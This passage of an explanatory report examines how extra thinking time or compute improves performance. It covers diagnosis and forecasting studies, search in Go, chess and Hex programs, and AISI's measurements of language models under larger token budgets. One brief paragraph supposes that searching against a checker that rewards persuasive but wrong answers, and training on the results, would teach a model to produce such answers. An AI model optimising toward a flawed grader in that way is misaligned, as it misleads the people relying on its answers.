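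Later studies also make the effect look less dependable. Staal and colleagues used the Rotterdam procedure on 117 residents and failed to produce availability bias. *The effect of prior experience on diagnostic reasoning* (Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues, 2020) found that a similar earlier case did not sway residents or experienced emergency physicians. *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (Lambe, Hevey and Kelly, 2018) tested short and long versions of guided reflection on 186 students, and neither improved accuracy. Students may know too little medicine for reflection to help them. Structured reflection probably helps most when a doctor knows enough to make the right diagnosis but has fixed on a wrong one.

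### More thought or more facts

A doctor can be careful by spending ten minutes thinking about a case or ten minutes ordering and reading a blood test, but only the test provides new information about the patient. Thinking can work out what the known facts imply but cannot settle a question they leave open.

Monteiro and colleagues wrote each of their test cases to fit two diagnoses about equally, with five clinical features pointing to each diagnosis. If the features are balanced, a doctor has a 50% chance of choosing correctly, however long they think about the case. A test that identifies the right diagnosis 90% of the time would raise that chance to 90%.

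New facts do not always help, though. A test, like further thought, is useful only if it might change the decision. Monteiro and colleagues cite an older study in which primary care doctors' diagnostic ideas were right 78% of the time when they knew only the patient's main complaint. The patient's history raised their accuracy somewhat, but the physical examination and tests did not raise it further.

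They also cite research in which doctors who thought of the correct diagnosis within the first few minutes were eventually right 95% of the time, compared with 20% for those who did not. Easy cases probably account for part of that gap, but it still suggests that doctors often fail because the correct diagnosis never occurs to them. Testing can't correct this if nobody thinks to test for the disease.

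An AI agent that runs code or looks something up gains new facts in the same way, while a reasoning model without tools has only the question and what it learned in training. If an agent does better with a larger budget, some of the improvement may therefore come from new information rather than from deliberation.

### Forecasting tournaments

Kahneman and Klein's main example of an environment without valid cues is long-term political forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock reported in 2005 that experts' long-term forecasts were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task is impossible because history depends on too many accidents, such as Hitler, Stalin and Mao being born male.

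Shorter-range forecasts turned out to be easier. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, began a tournament in which university teams collected forecasts from volunteers. The questions, such as whether a leader would lose office by a certain date, had clear answers and mostly closed within months. Barbara Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues ran the winning team and found that some volunteers were consistently more accurate than others, which would be very unlikely if the forecasts had been pure guesswork.

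The organisers measured accuracy with the Brier score. In its simplest form, for an event that either happens or doesn't, this is

Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

The tournament is useful for studying deliberation because forecasters can spend effort in several ways, and the evidence for some of them is much better than for others.

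There is good evidence that training in probability improves forecasts. Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to take a short course or not, and those who took it made more accurate forecasts. Among other things, the course taught them to start from the base rate, which is how often similar events had happened in the past, so they did more than think for longer.

Working in teams also improved accuracy in a randomised comparison. Team members shared both news and arguments, so the improvement reflects more information as well as more thought.

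Volunteers who revised their probabilities more often made more accurate forecasts, but nobody had randomly assigned them to do so, and keen forecasters probably differ from others in many ways. Forecasters also update largely in response to news, such as an election poll, which is quite different from a doctor rereading the same case.

**Decomposition** means splitting a question into parts. Suppose a treaty takes effect only if governments sign it and parliament then ratifies it. If the chance of signing is 70% and the chance of ratification after signing is 50%, the chance of both is 35%, which may be lower than a first impression based on how likely each step seems. Tetlock describes decomposition as a habit of the best forecasters, but that is weaker evidence than an experiment. Decomposition can mislead if the forecaster leaves out another way for the event to happen.

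**Pooling judgements** has a mathematical advantage. Whenever forecasters disagree, their average forecast has a lower squared error than they do on average. Suppose one person forecasts 80% and another 50%. If the event happens, their squared errors are 0.04 and 0.25, which average 0.145, while their average forecast of 65% has a squared error of 0.1225. The difference is also 0.0225 if the event does not happen. The average forecast may still do worse than the best individual forecast, and it cannot remove an error that all the forecasters share. Majority votes among a language model's answers have the same weakness with shared errors.

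Mellers and colleagues also found that volunteers who spent more time on their forecasts were more accurate, whereas doctors were less accurate when they took longer. These findings are compatible because forecasters who spend more time may be more motivated and read more news, while doctors take longer over cases they do not recognise. The tournament offers little direct evidence on how an extra ten minutes with the same facts would affect accuracy.

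The table compares these activities with chess. Its ratings of cues and feedback are rough because both vary between tasks within a profession.

| Activity | Valid cues | Feedback | Observed returns to deliberation | Evidence on returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament chess | Strong | Fast and clear | Roughly 100 Elo points per doubling between rapid and classical speeds | Fairly good |
| Commanding at a fire | Fairly strong in familiar fires | Often fast | Unknown, as the studies describe decisions and not their results | Very thin |
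| Diagnosis, with an instruction to be careful | Fairly strong | Often late or missing | Close to zero for 20 extra seconds | Moderate |
| Diagnosis, with structured reflection | Fairly strong | Often late or missing | Positive after misleading cases in one study of residents, none in students | Thin and mixed |
| Political forecasts, months ahead | Moderate to weak | Slow but clear | Positive for training, teamwork and pooling, unclear for longer thought alone | Good for training and teams, thin for time |
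| Political forecasts, many years ahead | Very weak | Extremely slow | Probably small | Very thin |

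## Game programs with and without search

Researchers can switch off the search in many game programs and measure how well the rest of the program plays, but they can't completely stop a grandmaster from calculating. Games are therefore the one setting where researchers can measure recognition almost by itself, as well as how much search adds to it.

### How a network guides a search

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, published by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues in 2017, describes DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go, a board game in which two players surround territory with stones. Its neural network takes in a position and produces a policy and a value. The policy gives each possible move a probability, so it proposes candidates. The value estimates the player's chance of winning, so it acts as a checker. Earlier versions of AlphaGo used separate policy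 and value networks.

Tree search combines the two. The program runs many simulations, each of which follows a line of moves to a position it has not yet examined. The network judges that position, and the program adds the result to the running average for every move on the line. At each step of a simulation, the program follows the move with the highest

average value so far + a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N)

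where P is the policy's probability for the move and N is how often earlier simulations have chosen it.

Suppose the policy gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 10%. The first simulations mostly follow A, because its bonus is larger. That bonus shrinks with each visit, so if the positions after A average a 45% chance of winning and those after B average 55%, the search moves to B. After the last simulation, the program favours the move it visited most.

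### Go with the search switched off

After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with five seconds per move. The network alone, playing its highest-probability move without search, had a rating of 3,055. Taken literally, the gap of 2,130 points means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

The network alone, using recognition without search, was still nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which had a rating of 3,144. AlphaGo Fan had beaten the European champion about two years earlier, in 2015, by combining recognition with search on 176 graphics processors.

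A smaller version of the network ran 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds. If the larger one was half as fast, it could run about 10,000 simulations in five seconds, or about 13 doublings from a single evaluation of the position. The gain from search therefore averages roughly 160 Elo points per doubling, although it was probably not spread evenly.

### Grandmaster-level chess without search

AlphaGo Zero's developers designed its network to work with search, so the network's strength without search may understate what recognition can achieve. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network specifically to play chess without search. They took positions from 10 million online games, had Stockfish estimate the value of every legal move, and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict those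 values. The program plays the move with the highest predicted value.

The model reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess. Memorised positions cannot explain this, since only about 1% of the puzzle positions in the researchers' test had appeared in training.

They also ran a tournament between programs with and without search. The ratings are on a different scale from the Lichess one:

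| Program | Search | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy only | None | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value only | Compares positions one move ahead | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, policy only | None | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value only | Compares positions one move ahead | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
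| Ruoss and colleagues' transformer | None | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

AlphaZero is DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, and Leela is an open-source program built on the same ideas. With 400 simulations each, AlphaZero gained 693 points over its policy alone, and Leela, which had the better policy, gained 566. One would expect the program with the better policy to gain less if recognition had already replaced some of the search, but two programs are too few to establish a pattern.

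The transformer's grandmaster rating needs some qualification. The network runs once for each legal move, about 30 times per position, so the program does compare moves, though without considering the opponent's replies. When the top five moves all seemed almost certain to win, the program also used Stockfish to avoid aimless play. Its rating against other programs on Lichess was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why this was lower than its rating against people: people resign lost games that programs play on, the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

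Later networks have removed some of these doubts. The Leela team's *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a design that outperformed Ruoss and colleagues' networks with less computation. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies BT4, a Leela network that plays at grandmaster level from its policy alone, using one pass per move. But the strongest chess programs still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela on an April 2026 list of computer players.

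### What happens inside one pass

One pass through a network is a sequence of steps, so it may not be equivalent to recognition. In a transformer, each layer works on the results of the one before.

Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied Maia-3, a network that imitates human players and takes a rating as an input. He raised this rating from 700 to 2500 without retraining the network. The network has eight layers, each with 16 attention heads that carry information between squares. At each rating, Litman removed the 128 heads one at a time and measured how much each removal changed the network's score for a particular move. He used the sizes of these changes to calculate the average layer on which the move depended.

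For moves that attack the king and queen at once, this average moved deeper by 0.52 to 0.88 layers, depending on the piece. It rose at each of the 18 steps in rating. One early head contributed about the same amount at all ratings, while some later heads contributed several times more at high ratings than at low ones.

Confidence does not seem to explain the result, because the average also moved deeper for blunders, which the network became less likely to play as the rating rose. A second method that did not remove heads gave a similar pattern. But most of the experiments used a single small network. Roughly half or more of the shift also came between ratings of 700 and 1100, so the result is weaker evidence about differences among strong players.

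Litman compares the result with van Opheusden and colleagues' finding that people plan further ahead as they gain expertise. The comparison is loose because a layer does not correspond to a move. If the deeper layers mainly looked further ahead, one would expect a larger shift for a checkmate in three moves than for a checkmate in one, but the shifts were about the same.

Ruoss and colleagues' experiments also suggest that successive steps matter. Among networks of equal total size, one with 16 layers solved 81% of a set of puzzles, while one with two layers solved 55%. A network with 32 layers did no better than the one with 16. A 2024 study by Erik Jenner and colleagues, which Litman cites, found that a Leela network had learned to look ahead within a single pass.

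Maia-3 runs all eight layers at every setting, so playing at a higher level takes no extra computation. One pass is therefore best understood as a short calculation of fixed length. It can still be recognition in this report's sense, but some learned patterns may produce results that a person would reach by calculating. Switching off a program's search removes only the search that researchers can observe and extend.

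### Turning search into recognition

AlphaGo Zero's network became strong by learning from its own searches. This is a form of amortisation, and researchers call the repeated cycle expert iteration:

1. The program plays against itself and searches before each move. In the earlier example, the network gave move B 10%. If 1,200 of 1,600 simulations choose B, the search gives it 75%.
2. Training adjusts the network so that its probability for B moves from 10% towards 75%, and so that its value better predicts who won the game.
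3. The program plays new games with the improved network. Its searches now start with better candidates and better judgements, so they can find moves that the previous searches missed.

Training does this by reducing

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + a penalty for large weights

Here z is the result of the game, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and v is the network's prediction of that result. The sum runs over the possible moves, where π is the probability the search gave each move and p is the probability the network gave it. The first term penalises errors in predicting the result, and the second penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's.

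AlphaGo Zero began with random moves. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on the moves of human experts. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program was playing better Go within 24 hours.

Some kinds of search seem harder to amortise than others. Beginners soon learn about ladders, in which one player chases a group of stones across the board with a long series of forced moves. AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training. A person can follow a ladder by applying a simple rule many times, whereas a network has to estimate the result in a fixed number of steps.

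Ruoss and colleagues did one round of amortisation, training a network on positions that Stockfish had labelled. The labelling took the equivalent of 8,864 days on one processor, but the network can use the results in every game. It still played about 400 Elo points below Stockfish. AlphaGo Zero's method repeats the training, and each round also improves the search that the network learns from, because that search uses the newly trained network. This can continue as long as the search finds better moves than the network proposes on its own.

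In 1988 the psychologist Gordon Logan proposed a similar account of human practice, called instance theory. A person who is asked which letter comes four places after F has to count through the alphabet at first. Each time they solve the problem, they store a memory of the answer. The next time, counting and recall happen in parallel, and the person gives whichever answer comes first. Suppose each memory has an independent 15% chance of coming to mind before the person finishes counting. With one memory, the person will usually finish counting first, but with twelve, there is an 86% chance that they remember the answer first. With practice, people gradually come to answer from memory without ever deciding to stop calculating.

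In Logan's instance theory, people remember particular problems, so practising one set should help little with another. The chess networks differ mainly in that they handle positions they have never seen, which makes them more like a master as chunking theory describes one. Another difference is that instance theory explains how people reach the same answer faster, whereas AlphaGo Zero's training produces better answers.

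### Trading training for search in Hex

Amortisation implies that a system with more training should need less search to play equally well. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this trade-off in Hex, where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 snapshots at different stages of training. He played the snapshots against each other and set the rating of perfect play at zero.

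Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo points to the best available program. That is 150 points per doubling, or an expected score of about 70% against an opponent trained with half as much computation. Jones notes that a simple guessing game gives a similar result. Each player draws one random number per unit of computation, and the highest number wins, so a player with twice as many draws as their opponent wins two-thirds of the time. The similarity may be a coincidence, but the game resembles the earlier account of thinking as repeated attempts with a perfect checker.

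On the 9×9 board, Jones also varied the size of the search during play from one position to 512. Ten times as much training could replace about 15 times as much search. A program that needed to search 450 positions would need about 30 after ten times the training, and about two after a hundred times. Further training could then replace little more search, because a search must examine at least one position.

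As an equation, the result is roughly

strength = f(log₁₀ search + 1.18 × log₁₀ training)

where f is an S-shaped curve and 1.18 is the logarithm of 15. Each tenfold increase in training therefore moves the returns curve to the left by a factor of 15 without changing its shape. This makes extra search more valuable for a program near the bottom of the curve and less valuable for one near the top, as the theory predicted. A returns curve measured halfway through training may therefore be a poor guide to the finished system.

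Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training. He suggests that they differ because search has to improve only one decision, while training has to improve decisions across every position that might arise. But training happens once and search happens at every move, so the better use of compute depends partly on how much the program will be used.

The trade has limited support outside this experiment, which measured it on one board size in one game, with networks small enough to train in hours and a game simple enough for them to master. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) accurately extrapolated one of Jones's search curves, and *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports similar effects of training computation in Connect Four and Pentago. Neither paper tests the rate of ten to fifteen in another game or in language models.

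### Elo gained per doubling of thinking time

Chess programs allow a larger test of the returns to search because they can play thousands of games against copies of themselves that have more or less time. Such experiments showed diminishing returns long ago. Ernst Heinz found them with 95% confidence in 17,150 games played by Fritz 6.

In 2016 Andreas Strangmüller had the program Komodo 9.3 play 3,000 games at each of eight pairs of time limits, with one side getting twice as long as the other. Some of the results, from Chess Programming Wiki's *Match Statistics*, are below. The last column is calculated from them.

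| Seconds per game for each side | Elo gain from doubling | Drawn games | Wins per loss for the side with more time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 against 10 | 144 | 49% | 7.7 |
| 160 against 80 | 101 | 63% | 7.6 |
| 320 against 160 | 93 | 65% | 7.3 |
| 640 against 320 | 73 | 70% | 5.8 |
| 2,560 against 1,280 | 51 | 77% | 4.3 |

Each player also got a little extra time per move. The program kept improving over all eight doublings, gaining 766 points in total, but the last doubling added only about a third as much as the first.

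Draws could cause some of this. The Stockfish project gives the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner is clearly better, but the result implies a lead of only about 60 points. In the Komodo matches, the gain fell by about a third between the first and third rows of the table, while the number of wins per loss hardly changed. More draws can explain most of that fall. In later rows, the side with more time also won fewer games per loss, so draws are not the whole explanation.

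The Stockfish project's *Useful data* allows a more direct check. Its testers gave Stockfish 14 different amounts of time against Stockfish 17, whose time stayed fixed. They used both balanced openings and openings that favour one side, which lead to fewer draws. They also calculated a measure that depends much less on the choice of opening. Each opening is the start of two games with the colours reversed, and the measure ignores pairs that end level. These are the average gains over the first two doublings of Stockfish 14's time:

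| Measure | Per doubling, from 10 seconds | Per doubling, from 60 seconds | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo, balanced openings | 49 | 26 | 46% |
| Elo, unbalanced openings | 62 | 38 | 39% |
| Game-pair measure, balanced openings | 66 | 52 | 21% |
| Game-pair measure, unbalanced openings | 72 | 61 | 15% |

The game-pair measure uses its own scale, so only its percentages can be compared with the Elo rows. With balanced openings, excluding tied pairs removes about half of the apparent shrinkage. The rest seems to be a real decline in the value of additional search.

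Returns also diminish where draws between programs cannot affect the results. Guid and Bratko had programs search more than 40,000 individual positions from grandmaster games to increasing depths. Returns diminished at a rate that depended on the value of the position and the quality of the program's evaluations. Jones's curves for Hex, a game without draws, also levelled off.

The effect of draws is real, though, because better moves cannot change the result if neither side makes a losing mistake. An analyst who wants the best move should care about the game-pair measure, but someone who only wants to win more games does gain less from each doubling.

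These gains are similar to the rough figure of 100 points per doubling for elite human players, but the similarity doesn't show that humans and programs follow the same law. The programs examine far more positions than humans do, and most of these matches were between copies of the same program, which may exaggerate differences in strength.

Improvements to a program can also change the shape of its curve. According to *Useful data*, Stockfish 14 needs about six times as long to match Stockfish 17 in games of 10 seconds per side, but about 16 times as long in games of 60 seconds. The newer program's advantage therefore grows with the budget, whereas the advantage of better training in Jones's Hex experiment was a constant factor. One likely reason is that Stockfish 17 discards unpromising moves more aggressively. To look 49 single moves ahead from the starting position, Stockfish 10 examines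 about 338 times as many positions as Stockfish 17. By the earlier formula for depth, a program that considers fewer moves at each step gains more depth from every increase in budget.

### How far the analogy with games goes

Three features of games make search and amortisation unusually effective, and language models often have to work without them.

A chess program can compute exactly which position follows each move, while a language model planning a negotiation has to predict how people will respond. If each prediction has a 95% chance of being right, a plan that depends on ten of them has only about a 60% chance of getting them all right. Looking further ahead may then add more error than insight. Games also offer far fewer choices, as Ellis-Mohr and colleagues point out. A chess player usually has a few dozen legal moves, while a writer could continue a sentence in countless ways.

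Go is fast to simulate. AlphaGo Zero could run 1,600 simulations in less than half a second and played 29 million training games in 40 days. An agent that has to run slow software tests gets far fewer tries, and one that has to wait for a laboratory experiment may get only a handful.

Every game ends with a score that nobody disputes, so training can correct the network's evaluations even when its search was wrong. Mathematics with a proof checker and programming with thorough tests come close to this. Essays and business plans have no such score. If the checker used for them gives higher scores to answers that are persuasive but wrong, more search will find more of those answers, and training the model on the search results will teach it to produce them immediately.

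## Language models given larger budgets

Researchers can test a language model much as they test a game program, by keeping the model fixed and giving it more computation. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues did this at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They used three models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. Stronger models have appeared since, so the differences between budgets are more useful here than the scores.

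Each model attempted five main benchmarks:

- FrontierMath, with 12 very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check.
- Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), with 100 expert-level questions from many fields. The models had no tools, and the researchers left out multiple-choice questions.
- TerminalBench, with 86 tasks on a computer's command line.
- SWE-Bench Pro, with 100 tasks from real software projects.
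- HealthBench, with 100 difficult medical conversations that a grader marks against criteria written by doctors.

The researchers also reused AISI's earlier data from two cybersecurity tests: a set of 71 hacking puzzles and The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

Each run, meaning one continuous attempt at a task, had a budget of 5 million tokens on HLE, 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro, 10 million on the other main benchmarks, and up to 100 million in the cybersecurity data. These totals include both what the model reads and what it writes. An agent rereads its earlier work at every step, so rereading can use much of the budget. When the text reached 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier parts with its own summary, which let it work for longer than its context window would otherwise allow.

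A model could submit up to 999 answers in a run. In one condition it was told only that its answer had been saved. In the other it was told whether the answer was right, and the run ended at the first correct one. On HealthBench it was told how many points it had scored. The researchers also stopped a run when the model submitted essentially the same answer three or more times in a row. Each model did five runs of every task in each condition.

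### Gains beyond the usual budget

McFadyen and colleagues compared scores at their own budget limits with scores at the largest budgets other evaluators typically use. The last column shows each gain divided by the number of tenfold increases in budget, which makes the benchmarks easier to compare.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Tested budget | Gain in points | Points per tenfold increase |
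|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 12 |
| HLE | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The small gain on TerminalBench is misleading because the budget rose by only 37%. Scores were still rising at a rate not far below FrontierMath's, although such a small budget increase gives only a rough estimate. On HealthBench, by contrast, 625 times the usual budget added almost nothing to the score.

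The two large gains are uncertain, with margins of error nearly as large as the gains. FrontierMath had only 12 problems, so each is worth more than eight points, and the average gain amounts to fewer than one and a half problems. These problems are public, so the newer models may also have seen some of them in training.

The researchers also checked whether each curve was still rising at the end. They treated a curve as flat if, at the rate of the last doubling, ten times the budget would add less than one point. By this measure, all six models tested on TerminalBench and all ten tested on the hacking puzzles were still improving, while every model tested on HealthBench had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. On The Last Ones, the oldest and newest of five models levelled off, but a plateau alone does not show why. The oldest was probably too weak to get further, while the newest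 had already completed most of the steps.

### Why another report gives 25% for software

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a post from July 2026, gives a much larger figure for software. Performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro increased by about 25% when budgets rose from 1 to 10 million tokens.

The main difference is the starting point. McFadyen and colleagues measured gains from the top of the usual range (7.3 million tokens on TerminalBench and 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro). The post's gains start from one million tokens, near the bottom of that range, so they include improvements that the table leaves out.

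The 25% also seems to be a proportional increase. The post gives about 22% for mathematics and academic tasks, and FrontierMath's rise from about 51% to 62.5% is a proportional increase of 23%. If the software figure is also proportional, the average score rose from about 53% to 66%, or 13 points, so the two reports are compatible. A developer who allows only a million tokens for a software task probably loses a good deal of performance, but going beyond 16 million adds little on SWE-Bench Pro.

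### A score that cannot fall

All these gains depend on how the researchers scored the runs. Each run kept the score of its best answer, even if the model later replaced it with a worse one, so the curves could never fall.

Scoring a run by its best submission makes sense when the model finds out whether each answer is right, because it can stop at the first correct one. Without feedback, this method gives the model credit for an answer it may have abandoned, as if a perfect checker had picked the best submission.

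The earlier formula for revision shows how much the scoring rule can matter. Suppose a model starts with 85% of its answers right, and in each round keeps 95% of its right answers and fixes 15% of its wrong ones. After five rounds, about 78% of its final answers are right, a loss of seven points. If a run instead counts as correct when it contained a right answer at any point, the score is 93%, a gain of eight points.

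McFadyen and colleagues rescored the runs without feedback, using only the first or the last submission. Scores fell on most benchmarks, but not on SWE-Bench Pro, where models that reached a correct answer stayed with it. Scores fell most on HealthBench, and the researchers attribute this to models reaching good answers and then moving away from them.

Grading errors could explain some of the HealthBench drop. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, graded the answers, and its scores differed from the consensus of two stronger models with a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. If a model submitted three equally good answers and the grading errors were independent, the highest of the three scores would be about 0.20 too high on average, so the last answer would tend to look worse than the best-scoring one. The errors were partly shared between answers to the same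 question, so the real effect is probably smaller.

In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the lost performance on some benchmarks. In practice, users would need a selector like this, or a real checker, to get results close to the published curves.

### What feedback adds

Repeated submission helped on every main benchmark. The table gives the rise from a run's first answer to its best one, averaged over models:

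| Benchmark | Gain without feedback, in points | Gain with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| HLE | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 |

Feedback clearly made eventual success more likely only on HLE and SWE-Bench Pro. On the other three benchmarks, the differences could be due to chance.

HealthBench gains 12.7 points here but only 0.3 in the earlier table. One likely reason is that the measures differ, since this one counts how many answers pass a threshold. Another is that medical answers are short, so the three submissions that were enough for 90% of the gain could easily fit within the usual 16,000 tokens.

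Feedback probably matters so much on HLE because models otherwise settle on an answer too early. Without it, 98% of HLE runs ended because the model kept repeating itself, and only 2% used up the budget, so most of the 5 million tokens went unused. Much like the chess players who kept returning to a familiar solution, a model that has settled on an answer has little to prompt it to look for another unless it is told that the answer is wrong.

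On TerminalBench, models without feedback used up the budget in about a third of runs. Models needed 14 submissions to get 90% of their total gain without feedback, compared with five with it. Knowing whether a solution works seems to save a lot of effort on this benchmark.

But feedback from an answer key is new information, so not all of the 25 points are returns to deliberation. Each rejection rules out an answer, so a model with hundreds of tries can get some questions right partly by guessing. If the answer is a whole number between 1 and 20, the model needs at most 20 tries. Removing the multiple-choice questions reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it.

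A programmer with good tests or a mathematician with a proof checker can realistically get this kind of feedback, but someone asking an expert question usually has no answer key. For that person, the gain on HLE from a larger budget without feedback is a better guide. It was 8.3 points, or about four points for each tenfold increase in budget. The models had no tools on HLE, so this gain is also one of the study's cleaner measures of deliberation, though it still counts the best answer in each run.

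### One long run or several short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one run with ten independent runs, each with a tenth of the tokens. They counted a task as solved if any of the ten solved it, which again assumes a perfect checker.

| Benchmark | One run at the full budget | Ten runs sharing it | Total budget at which ten runs pull ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 tokens |
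| HLE | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

On the last three benchmarks, a model has to explore files, run code or correct mistakes before it can solve a problem. If a modest budget is split across ten runs, each run is too short to do this. A question on HLE may need only one good idea, so ten separate runs are more useful there.

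The two largest differences probably overstate the advantage of parallel runs. Single HLE runs usually stopped well before their limit, so ten runs may have used many more tokens. On HealthBench, counting only the best of ten runs gives ten chances of a lucky grade. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the grading errors cancel out because they go in both directions, but that applies only to averages. The HLE grader was much more reliable, accepting only one of 2,186 wrong answers in a check against stronger models.

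Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, give a simple formula for what parallel attempts can add when each gets a numerical score:

expected best of N attempts = μ + σ × a(N)

If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten attempts is expected to score about 1.54 standard deviations above the average attempt, and the best of a hundred about 2.51. Going from ten attempts to a hundred thus adds less than one standard deviation. On one machine-learning task, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8. The expected score for the best of ten was 70, and the researchers measured 69.

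A strong model that performs consistently has a high μ and a small σ, so repeating its attempts adds little. This would explain why newer models in McFadyen and colleagues' study generally gained less from parallel runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did slightly worse when their budget was split between parallel runs.

Making each run longer can also improve scores only slightly. On the same machine-learning task, agents that worked for 12 hours averaged 52.7, compared with 52.0 after six hours. Two independent six-hour attempts take the same total time as one 12-hour attempt, and by the formula the better of the two should score about 59.

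Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, looked for the point at which starting a new run becomes a better use of tokens than continuing the old one. They gave four agents up to 100 million tokens on open-ended problems, where a solution can always improve, and rated each agent's best solution so far on an Elo scale.

For comparison, the best of ten independent attempts beats a single attempt ten times out of eleven, by the same arithmetic as in the guessing game that Jones compared with Hex. That is a gain of 400 Elo points for each tenfold increase in budget.

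Several agents at first improved faster than independent attempts would, because they could build on their earlier work. Their gains then slowed, and at the largest budgets all four were improving more slowly than that, on average across the problems. One agent reached this crossover at 38 million tokens on a shape-packing problem. With a total of 100 million tokens, the solution from three runs was rated 264 Elo points above the one from a single long run and 355 above the one from ten short runs. Taken literally, those gaps mean it would win about 82% of comparisons with the single-run solution and 89% with the ten-run solution.

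Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent commits to an approach early and finds it harder to abandon over time. The agent then keeps improving its solution without reconsidering the approach. This is a hypothesis, but it fits what McFadyen and colleagues saw when models repeated their answers. A fresh run removes the attachment, but the agent has to relearn everything useful from the old run.

### What newer models do better

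A newer model can score higher because it solves new tasks, solves the old ones more often, or gets there with fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measured these separately. **Reach** is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs, which excludes most lucky successes. **Reliability** is how often it solves the tasks within its reach. **Efficiency** is how few tokens it writes before it solves them. The table gives the estimated change from the oldest to the newest model on tasks of average difficulty, with the token figures calculated from the researchers' coefficients:

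| Benchmark | Reach, in points | Reliability, in points | Tokens needed by the newest model, relative to the oldest |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | No clear change |
| Hacking puzzles | +49 | +22 | 25% |
| TerminalBench | +25 | +15 | 67% |
| HLE | +19 | +22 | No clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 | No clear change | 51% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | 81% |

Reach improved on all six benchmarks and reliability on five, but efficiency on only four. Newer models also take on harder tasks, which might need more tokens and hide some of the efficiency gains. The gains on those four benchmarks remained when the researchers counted only the tasks that every model could solve. The FrontierMath figures are again based on only 12 problems.

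The theory described earlier predicts that better recognition makes search more valuable on hard problems and less valuable on easy ones. Both effects appear in the data. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the hacking puzzles, newer models generally gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens once they had started solving tasks. But on HLE and TerminalBench they tended to gain less from resubmitting answers, because more of their first answers were right. So the choice of budget can also change how fast AI appears to be improving.

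This is weaker evidence about recognition than the game experiments. Researchers can't switch off a language model's search as cleanly as a chess program's, and newer models may be better at using tools, noticing errors or keeping track of a long task. Any of these would make a larger budget more valuable without improving the model's first idea. Progress is also uneven. According to AISI, newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

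### Two successes after days of work

Benchmarks rarely give a model days to work on an unsolved problem. Two results from 2026 show what can happen when a model is given that chance.

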